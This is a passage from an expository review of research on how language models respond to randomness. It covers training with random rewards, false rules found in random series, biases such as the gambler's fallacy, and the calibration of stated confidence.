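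Despite this, the agent did slightly better than its teacher over 300 rounds, with an average reward of 1.05 compared with 1.04. Abandoning the better option early loses little reward if it seldom happens and the game ends soon. In a much longer game, every run stuck on a worse option would keep losing reward, while UCB would eventually return to the better one.

When the agent that imitated written calculations was trained only on examples from games with rewards of 0 and 1, it miscalculated scores in games with negative rewards, and its choices often didn't follow its own results. An agent rewarded during training for agreeing with UCB performed better under the same change in rewards.

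### More exploration and more greed

Schmied and colleagues found that training increased exploration, and Chen and colleagues found that it made agents greedier. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how many options an agent tries at all, and the second concerns whether it returns to an option that has done badly. For example, an agent can try all ten buttons in the first ten rounds and then give up on the best one after two unlucky results.

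The models also started from opposite extremes. The small Gemma model ignored most of the buttons and copied its earlier choices, so trying more of them could raise its reward. Qwen already spread its choices too widely in a game with five options, so it gained by concentrating on the ones that had given rewards. In both cases, training moved the model toward behavior that earns more reward in 50 rounds.

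Neither result shows how the strongest current models behave after training, because the models tested were small and newer generations have long replaced them. The two experiments also differed in the number of options and the form of the history. The results do show that "reinforcement learning increases exploration" is too broad a claim unless it is qualified by the model's starting behavior and the length of the game. They also give little support to the idea that reward training produces probability matching, since a matcher would keep returning to every option that sometimes gives a reward, however long the game lasted.

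### Rewards assigned by chance

In the coin game, each reward is uncertain, but predicting heads still earns more on average. Researchers have also trained models on rewards unrelated to their answers. Every option then has the same mean reward, so the expected policy-gradient update is zero.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Accuracy also rose when the chance of a random reward was 70 percent, 30 percent or even 0.1 percent. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly did not improve with random rewards.

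Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. These solutions were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the actual gain.

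Shao and colleagues also directly tested the habit of writing code by making the untrained model begin every solution with a sentence about using Python. This raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. So writing code can cause part of the improvement, but only in a model that does it well.

#### How chance can strengthen a habit

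Suppose a program samples 16 solutions, ten of which use code, and rewards eight of the 16 at random. If seven of the eight rewarded solutions use code, the update makes code more likely. Another random draw could just as easily have made it less likely. Accidental rewards strengthen whatever behavior they follow, which is how Skinner explained his pigeons' habits.

These accidents leave the average score z unchanged, but individual runs can drift apart. Suppose random rewards move z up or down by 1 with equal probability. A model that predicts heads 70 percent of the time moves to either 86 or 46 percent. Averaged over the two outcomes, its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, falls from 0.88 to 0.79 bits. A model that starts at 90 percent moves to either 96 or 77 percent, and its average entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.51 bits.

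Peter Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derived the general result for small updates in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. With two options, random rewards lower entropy on average if the starting probability is between 17.6 and 82.4 percent, and raise it otherwise. Random rewards alone can therefore make a model that mixes its choices more one-sided in a particular run. But on average they don't favor the more common choice, and they tend to weaken preferences that are already strong.

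#### Does clipping favor common behavior?

Shao and colleagues proposed that *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO, could make common behavior more common over many updates even if the rewards are random. Clipping removes any benefit from changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio in an update, usually 20 percent up or down. A token with a probability of 90 percent can never hit the upper limit, because it would need to reach 108 percent, but it can hit the lower one, at 72 percent. Clipping therefore limits some of the accidental decreases in its probability but none of the accidental increases. A token at 1 percent can hit both limits, at 1.2 and 0.8 percent.

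When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, and some runs got better while others got worse. But when Peter Chen and colleagues trained the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at most about a seventeenth as large as the ordinary update. A small steady bias from clipping could still matter over hundreds of steps, because the ordinary update averages zero under random rewards.

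In their runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, which supports a link between clipping and concentration. But accuracy improved in both cases, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains.

Peter Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If n of G sampled answers are correct, they calculate the average training signal that random rewards take away from the correct answers as

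n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss may explain why stronger models train more smoothly. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the loss equals the entire signal that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. On average, random rewards therefore don't teach the model which answers are right.

#### Memorized answers and lucky runs

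Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the MATH-500 problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, cites an experiment in which the model received the first 60 percent of each problem. It reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers, and reports no meaningful gain from them on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model toward memorized answers.

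Memorization probably accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found improvements on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training on text and another after a little more training on selective, task-focused material. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so differences in what they wrote or which answers were rewarded couldn't explain the results. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

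| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. But the average can be very misleading. In the second row, one run improved by 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. The best run shows what random rewards can bring out in this model rather than their usual effect. Identifying that run also requires checking answers against the truth, which the rewards contain no information about.

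The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained another version of OLMo 2 32 times with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent in every run. The instruction apparently brought out mathematical habits that chance rewards could then strengthen.

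*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of these gains as an open question, because the experiments differ in their models, prompts and use of clipping. All the main explanations involve the model's existing habits, such as writing code, recalling an answer or following a format. So in experiments on choice, a trained model's preference for one option doesn't prove that the option brought more reward. Training several copies on the same task, and others on random rewards, would show how much of the preference comes from the rewards and how much from luck and earlier habits.

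## Rules that language models report in random data

During training, a model can receive rewards by chance, whatever it does. A model with fixed weights can also mistake chance patterns for rules, because short random sequences usually contain several apparent regularities. If it looks for a rule, it is likely to find one, and may then report it or base its choices on it.

### How small samples produce false rules

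A player who keeps a separate record of what followed each sequence of three tosses has eight small samples instead of one large one. With the 70 percent coin, heads is the best prediction after every sequence, but tails can outnumber heads in a small sample by chance.

When a sequence has come up three times, its record contains three tosses. Tails leads in that record if two or three of them were tails, which has a probability of

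3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

For about one sequence in five, the record suggests a false rule, such as "tails follows heads, tails, heads". A player who follows this rule is right 30 percent of the time after heads, tails, heads, compared with 70 percent for a player who predicts heads.

The chance that none of the eight records misleads the player is 0.784⁸, or 14 percent, so the player finds at least one false rule 86 percent of the time. The table shows how this changes with larger samples.

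| Tosses recorded per sequence | Chance that tails leads in a record (%) | Chance of at least one false rule (%) | Accuracy when following the records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 86 | 61 |
| 5 | 16.3 | 76 | 63 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 56 | 66 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 34 | 68 |

For the rarest sequence, three tails in a row, it takes more than 500 tosses on average to record 15 outcomes.

Looking for rules does no harm if the player demands enough evidence. For example, the player might add ten imaginary tosses, seven heads and three tails, to each record. If the first three real tosses are all tails, the count is seven heads to six tails, and the player still predicts heads. However, the player also takes longer to discover a real pattern.

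### Number series without a rule

A language model can try far more than eight rules, because it can describe a series with any formula it can write. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, tested what models do when a series has no rule. The title refers to Francis Bacon's "idols of the tribe", which include the human tendency to suppose more order in the world than there is.

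The researchers prepared 724 number series and showed five models the first five numbers of each. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding eight each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one. Another 200 were random, and in half of these the numbers always increased. The researchers asked the models to explain "the regularity" in each series in one sentence. OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, graded all the explanations. An explanation counted as a success if it was consistent with the five numbers or, for series without a clear rule, if it called the series random.

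All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the 100 random series that did not have to increase, their success rate averaged 26.8 percent, and the best model, o3, reached 52 percent. In a preliminary test with 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1 answered that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. This rule fits the first two steps but then gives 40 instead of 25. In other cases, o3 and o4-mini gave explanations based on atomic numbers, tarot and telephone country codes.

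#### Does the question create the rules?

Asking a model to explain "the regularity" implies that one exists. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a prompt that let the model answer that the series was random. The table shows the results for the 100 random series.

| Model | Success, original prompt (%) | Success, "random" allowed (%) | Called random, original prompt (%) | Called random, "random" allowed (%) |
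|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 83 | 5 | 83 |
| o3 | 52 | 94 | 28 | 87 |
| o4-mini | 43 | 97 | 14 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 30 | 17 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Average | 26.8 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 75.8 |

For four of the five models, the wording of the question accounted for most of the failures. This is still a practical problem, because someone who asks a model to explain a pattern may not think to add that there might be none. Gemini gave a wrong explanation for 70 of the 100 series even when it had the option of calling them random.

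The new prompt also had a drawback. With it, o4-mini called 59 percent of one group of nearly regular series random, although only one number in each series broke the rule. These answers counted as successes in the scoring.

#### How many rules fit five numbers?

Five numbers are consistent with many rules. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial can pass through any five points, and the one that fits 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 continues with −68. A rule can therefore fit all the given numbers and still be spurious. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 answered that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 while those in even positions rise by 24. This rule fits all five numbers but doesn't help predict a random sixth.

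Ishikawa and colleagues counted a spurious rule as a success if it fit the series. o3 called the series random in only 28 of its 52 successes with the original prompt, so most of the other 24 were probably spurious rules that fit. Models therefore asserted spurious rules more often than the success rates suggest. The explanations that failed contradicted numbers in the prompt, so they were wrong even though many different rules could fit the series.

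#### Can a model grade the answers?

The researchers compared o3's grading with their own on 21 explanations, and the two agreed on whether the explanation was acceptable in 20 cases. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 76 percent. Individual percentages in the table may therefore be somewhat wrong, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 100 percent success on arithmetic series and 27 percent on random ones.

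When o3 graded its own 100 answers about random series, it accepted only 52. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 gave rules even when it recognized them as incorrect. However, o3 graded the answers in separate requests that also stated how each series was made, so the result shows that o3 can often detect a false rule when asked to check it, but not that it had detected the error when it wrote the rule.

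### Judging groups of different sizes

Sample size also affects how people judge groups. In experiments on *illusory correlation*, people read about good and bad behavior by members of a large group and a small one. They tend to associate the rarer behavior, usually the bad, with the smaller group, even when its rate is the same in both. According to one explanation, people link frequent things with each other, such as good behavior and the larger group.

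In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with about 100 people per task. In one task, players read 39 statements about two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. The statements described 18 good and 8 bad acts by the larger group, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by the smaller group. An investment task used 16 positive and 8 negative reports about one company, and 8 positive and 4 negative about another.

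In a third task, players rated how likely two events were to be connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 labeled "uncertain". In one scenario, emails between a boss and a coworker suddenly increase the day before the player learns they won't get a promotion. In the other, the owners of three construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and then all three raise their prices.

| Player | Chose smaller animal group (%) | Chose company with fewer reports (%) | Average connection rating |
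|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46 | 40 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 21 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 43 | 6.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 66 | 5.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28 | 37 | 4.14 |
| Average of nine models | 15 | 31 | 5.37 |

#### Is preferring the larger group an error?

Mai and colleagues treat a preference for the larger group as an illusion because the proportions are equal. But equal observed proportions don't have to produce equal estimates. If every possible rate of good behavior is equally plausible at the start, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*, the estimated rate after seeing the evidence is

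(good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2)

This gives 19/28, or 67.9 percent, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7 percent, for the smaller. For the companies, the estimates are 65.4 and 64.3 percent. The differences are tiny, but a player who wants the best expected result should always pick the larger group. By this standard, GPT-4o's choices were better than people's.

The result depends on the prior, which affects the estimate for the smaller group more because there is less evidence about it. A player who expects most animals to behave well 80 percent of the time could reasonably prefer the smaller group. So the main experiment doesn't show whether the models made an error.

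In one control experiment, Mai and colleagues gave the larger animal group 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group 9 good and 4 bad. The smaller group now had the higher proportion of good acts, and its estimated proportion was also higher under a uniform prior (66.7 versus 65.4 percent). Yet the four models in this control chose the smaller group only 22 to 35 percent of the time. In the investment version, three of the four still favored the company with more reports.

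This is better evidence of a bias toward groups with more observations, but it isn't conclusive. A player who starts with a stronger expectation, equivalent to having seen three good and three bad acts from each group, would narrowly prefer the larger group here too. The prompt also asked players to rely on their "general impression" and told them that there was no right or wrong answer, so their choices show a preference but not necessarily a belief that group size and good behavior are correlated.

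When the groups were equal in size, the same models usually chose the one with more good acts. But in 20 to 39 percent of replies, they chose animals from a group with 7 good acts out of 13 over one with 9 out of 13, which a maximizer would never do.

#### Ambiguous events

The connection ratings raise a different problem, because the events aren't random data. If three competitors meet and then all raise their prices, it's reasonable to suspect a secret agreement, so a rating above 4 isn't necessarily an error. In another control, the average ratings from four models fell to between 2.6 and 2.7 when the order of events counted against a connection, and rose to between 6.6 and 7.0 with direct evidence for one. The models therefore distinguished weak evidence from strong. Most rated the ambiguous cases higher than people did, but the experiment can't show which ratings were more accurate.

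#### Changing the models' internal activity

Mai and colleagues also tried to reduce these tendencies in three small open models by changing the models' internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks that activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They ran each task with and without a reminder to compare proportions or consider alternative explanations, and identified the ten features whose activity changed most. They then ran the task without the reminder and pushed the model's activity in the same direction while it wrote an answer.

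This *feature steering* raised the share of choices for the smaller animal group from 17 to 35 percent in Llama, from 28 to 57 percent in the DeepSeek model and from 11 to 32 percent in Gemma. Average connection ratings fell from 5.94 to 4.48 in Llama, from 4.14 to 3.80 in the DeepSeek model and from 5.12 to 4.04 in Gemma.

Changing internal activity can reproduce some of the effect of a written reminder, but the results don't show that these features caused the original preference, because the experimenters selected the features by how they responded to the reminder. The DeepSeek model's rating was already close to 4 and still fell, so steering may simply make a model less likely to report connections. Testing steering on cases with direct evidence would help distinguish a general drop in such reports from better judgment.

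### Errors about streaks

After a run of the same outcome, the *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that the other outcome is due, and the *hot-hand fallacy* is the belief that the run will continue. How much either fallacy lowers a player's accuracy depends on the odds. With the 70 percent coin, a player who thinks heads is due after three tails makes the best prediction, though for a bad reason, while a player who thinks tails is due after three heads loses accuracy.

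Some early models answered direct questions about such errors well. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on the gambler's fallacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro did so for only two. These questions are widely known, so models may have learned the answers from text. A model that answers correctly may also still be influenced by streaks in a game. As described earlier, models often alternate too much when they write coin flips. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, but producing a sequence is a different task from predicting one.

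#### Forecasting independent numbers

Forecasting tests the same problem less directly. Bini and colleagues showed models charts of numbers generated by

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t−1) + random noise

where ρ measures how strongly each value depends on the one before. When ρ is 0, the values are independent and the best forecast is always μ, their average. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, especially when it is low. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same error, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true value when forecasting one step ahead.

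The better models also appeared to make this error when forecasting five steps ahead, but Bini and colleagues calculated the implied ρ by taking a fifth root, which makes small reactions look large. If a forecast moves by 0.03 for each unit of change in the latest value, the implied ρ is about 0.5.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found that a newer model, Qwen3-32B, also overreacted. When it raised a forecast, the new forecast tended to be too high. The effect was strongest for independent numbers, with a coefficient of −0.456. For every 10 points the model raised its forecast, the actual value tended to be about 4.6 points further below it.

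This coefficient doesn't prove that the model was following recent values. If the old and new forecasts varied randomly around the correct average by the same amount, the expected coefficient would be −0.5, because half of the variation in the revisions would come from errors in the new forecast.

Their experiment with stock returns gives more direct evidence of extrapolation. An extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by about 0.39 points. In the simulated task, training on about 30,000 correct forecasts reduced the coefficient for independent numbers to −0.073, which was not statistically different from zero.

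### Causal claims from data without an effect

A false rule can also claim that one thing causes another. Suppose 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and 40 of 100 who don't take it also recover. The pill's apparent effect is

P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which treated patients did no better than untreated ones. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, and Gemini did so about a fifth of the time.

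Carro and colleagues count every rating above 0 as a sign of bias, which is slightly too strict because a short list can't rule out a small benefit and the scale has no negative numbers for a harmful treatment. Suppose a rating is the number of percentage points the treatment adds to the recovery rate, half of the patients took the treatment, and 40 percent of each group recovered. If a judge counts possible harm as 0, a reasonable average rating is about 4 for a list of 100 patients and 9 for a list of 20. The models' averages were much higher.

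The models rated invented treatments at least as highly as established drugs, so existing medical knowledge doesn't explain the high ratings. Some of the excess may come from the models avoiding the ends of a scale. The experiment had no human comparison group and all three models are old, so it doesn't show how current models compare with people.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on identifying causes in text, describes models that assert causes too readily. But it also reports that Qwen models often do not infer a cause even when the text gives enough evidence for one.

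### Does a stated rule change behavior?

Stating a false rule doesn't lower a player's score unless it changes the player's choices. A player can say that tails is due and still predict heads every time.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this connection. Six models played a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30 percent. Each dollar bet therefore lost ten cents on average, so the best strategy was to stop immediately. In some games each bet was $10, and in others the models chose how much to bet.

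Some of the models' explanations contained spurious rules. After three losses, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that they suggested "a potential cold streak". In another game, it noted that two $5 bets had won and two $10 bets had lost, and said that smaller bets might help. The size of the bet didn't affect the odds. The chance that two particular bets win and two others lose is about 4 percent, and a long game contains many sets of four bets where this pattern could appear.

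When models could choose their bets, the share of their money they bet rose by an average of 58 percent after a loss and 28 percent after a win. But Lee and colleagues counted every decrease as zero, so random variation in the bets also produces an average increase. For example, a model that randomly bet either 10 or 20 percent of its money each round would show an average increase of 25 percent after both wins and losses. The larger increase after losses is better evidence that the models were reacting to outcomes, although part of it comes from having less money after a loss.

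It is less clear whether the stated rules caused the bets. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 72 percent of games when it could choose its bets and 0.4 percent when it couldn't, yet it mentioned patterns less often when it could choose. Telling models that a hidden pattern might exist also raised the bankruptcy rate less than asking them to set a goal. The phrase "cold streak" doesn't imply a particular choice either, since a model could take a cold streak as a reason to stop or to expect a win soon.

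In other experiments, models based their choices on the order of random outcomes without stating a rule. In Horowitz and Plonsky's game, two older models almost always chose the option that had paid in the previous round, although each round was independent. Schmied and colleagues found that a model could write out a calculation and then make a choice that didn't match it. Researchers therefore need to measure stated rules and actions separately.

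None of these studies shows a model stating a false rule about random outcomes and then losing accuracy because it follows that rule. To test this, experimenters could ask a model for a rule after a series of random tosses, then record its predictions when the rule and maximizing predict different outcomes. They could also give the rule to new copies of the model and compare their predictions with those of copies that were not given the rule. This would resemble an agent reading a false lesson from its saved notes.

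## Stated probabilities, actions and calibration

Good calibration is compatible with maximizing, because a player can say "70 percent" before every toss and still always predict heads. But a good score is not evidence of calibration, because players who think heads has a 51 percent or a 99 percent chance also predict heads every time and are right just as often.

The exact probability matters once the player can decline to bet. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of

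p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and predicting heads earns 0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the same prediction loses 0.2 points on average, so the player should pass. The player who believes in 99 percent would keep betting on heads and keep losing.

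### Why honest reporting is optimal

A *scoring rule* grades a stated probability by what then happens. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If heads has probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

The term p(1−p) depends only on the coin, so the forecaster can't change it. The term (q−p)² is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability. Scoring rules that give honest forecasts the best expected score are called *proper*.

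For the 70 percent coin, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70 percent, 0.25 for stating 50 percent and 0.30 for stating 100 percent. A forecaster could also apply probability matching to the forecasts, by stating 100 percent on 70 percent of tosses and 0 percent on the rest. The expected penalty would then be 0.42, twice the minimum of 0.21.

Rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to state accurate probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, predicting heads earns 0.7 points on average, whatever probability the model states alongside it. Nor does this reward train the model to admit ignorance, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

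### Three ways to read a model's uncertainty

*Token probability* is the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes, such as "70 percent". *Sample agreement* is the share of repeated replies that give the most common answer. Two models can both state the odds of the coin correctly while one maximizes and the other matches.

| Model | Token probability of "heads" (%) | Sample agreement (%) | Stated confidence in heads (%) | Single replies correct (%) |
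|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Matcher | 70 | 70 | 70 | 58 |

The maximizer's token probability and sample agreement measure how firmly it has settled on an answer, so they overstate its accuracy by 30 points even though that answer is the best choice. The matcher's sample agreement correctly shows how often heads is right, but a user has to collect many replies and take the most common one to benefit. A user who takes a single reply gets only the matcher's lower accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains models so that their sample agreement tracks accuracy, which has the same drawback.

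Rewarding only correct answers pushes models toward the behavior in the maximizer's row, as the earlier derivation showed. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the best model under such a reward puts all its probability on one correct response. This is not true in general, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses gets the same reward.

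Token probability is even less informative when a model reasons before answering. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, drew 64 replies to each question from three small Qwen3 models. In 95 to almost 100 percent of replies, the token that gave the final decision had a probability above 99 percent, whether or not the decision was right. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with near certainty. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer and is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound.

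Token probability also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token probability was 15 percent after a bare question and 73 percent after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which looked better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence.

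Agreement between sampled replies remains useful if different reasoning traces reach different conclusions. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. On mathematics, stated confidence from a single reply reached 71 percent. Averaging stated confidence and agreement across two replies raised this to 84 percent, better than either measure alone with eight replies (81 and 79 percent). The gain was smaller in the humanities, from about 69 to 75 percent.

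Ranking answers well is different from being calibrated. In the coin game, a perfect forecaster states 70 percent before every toss, so it is calibrated but can't rank the tosses.

#### When stated confidence survives

A model writes its confidence separately from its answer, so it can answer "heads" every time and still write "70 percent", much as GPT-4o could describe distributions it couldn't sample from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities, but in Kim and Kang's five small models, stated confidence was further from accuracy on average than token probability was. Stated confidence can stay calibrated even when the model always gives the same answer, but only if something in training keeps the number tied to how often the model is right.

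### Calibration before and after post-training

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model's stated confidence is always 100 percent, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. This error therefore falls whenever accuracy rises, even though the stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

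Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answer directly are often well calibrated, whether or not they are accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but much less so afterwards.

Yaldiz and colleagues compared training methods on the same models and measured confidence as the probability of the decision token. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

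| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 80.5 | 16.8 |
| Correct answers as examples | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| Reward for correct answers (GRPO) | 83.8 | 14.8 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 82.4 | 10.6 |

GRPO reduced calibration error by two points and raised accuracy by three, but nearly all confidence values stayed close to 100 percent. Training on examples produced much better calibration, but those models answered without reasoning, so the probabilities of the decision token still had to reflect their uncertainty. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

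The calibration term trains the decision token toward certainty after a right answer and toward equal probabilities for all options after a wrong one. With two options and an answer that is right 70 percent of the time, these targets average 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 percent, so the method leaves some overconfidence even when it works perfectly.

In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, Ma and colleagues found that GRPO raised average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88 percent to more than 98 percent. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 31 to 36 points even though the model solved more problems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that training on human preferences can have a similar effect, because the reward models that stand in for human judges often give higher scores to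 confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

#### Stated confidence in recent commercial models

A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were AI-generated, its average stated confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy. In a question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model stated at least 90 percent confidence in 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5 percent, but 83 percent of them were correct.

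It did far worse on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol pick 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its stated chances averaged 62 percent, but it settled only about 10 percent of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10 percent every time would have scored about 0.09. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, since a forecaster with noisy estimates tends to pick problems it has overestimated, though a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have stayed calibrated on the problems it chose.

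Newer models are often better calibrated on the same test. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error fell from 16.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 9.6 for Sonnet 4.6. A human tester had the lowest error, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had errors of about 7 points, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 34.

Not all models are overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 23 percent confidence and 17 percent accuracy, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 14 and 11 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43 and 5 percent. The Claude models were underconfident. None of these tests compares a commercial model before and after post-training, so they can't show how much of the error post-training caused.

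There is also some evidence that models' actions now fit their stated probabilities better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on judging whether a text was faithful to its source, and found that newer commercial models gave verdicts that agreed more closely with their stated confidence than older ones did. Maximizing requires this agreement, because a model that puts the chance of "faithful" at 70 percent should give that verdict every time.

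### Rewards for calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1−p) − (q−p)² = p² − (q−p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest at q = p, where it equals p². In the coin game, answering "heads" with 70 percent confidence earns 0.49 on average, and answering "tails" with 30 percent confidence earns 0.09. A model does best if it always picks the more likely outcome and reports the odds honestly.

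Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0 percent confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest prediction of heads would receive a penalty of 0.21 on average. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one can bring this problem back. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence would earn zero.

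The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some questions lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. One comparison used a separate classifier trained to predict whether the model's answers were right.

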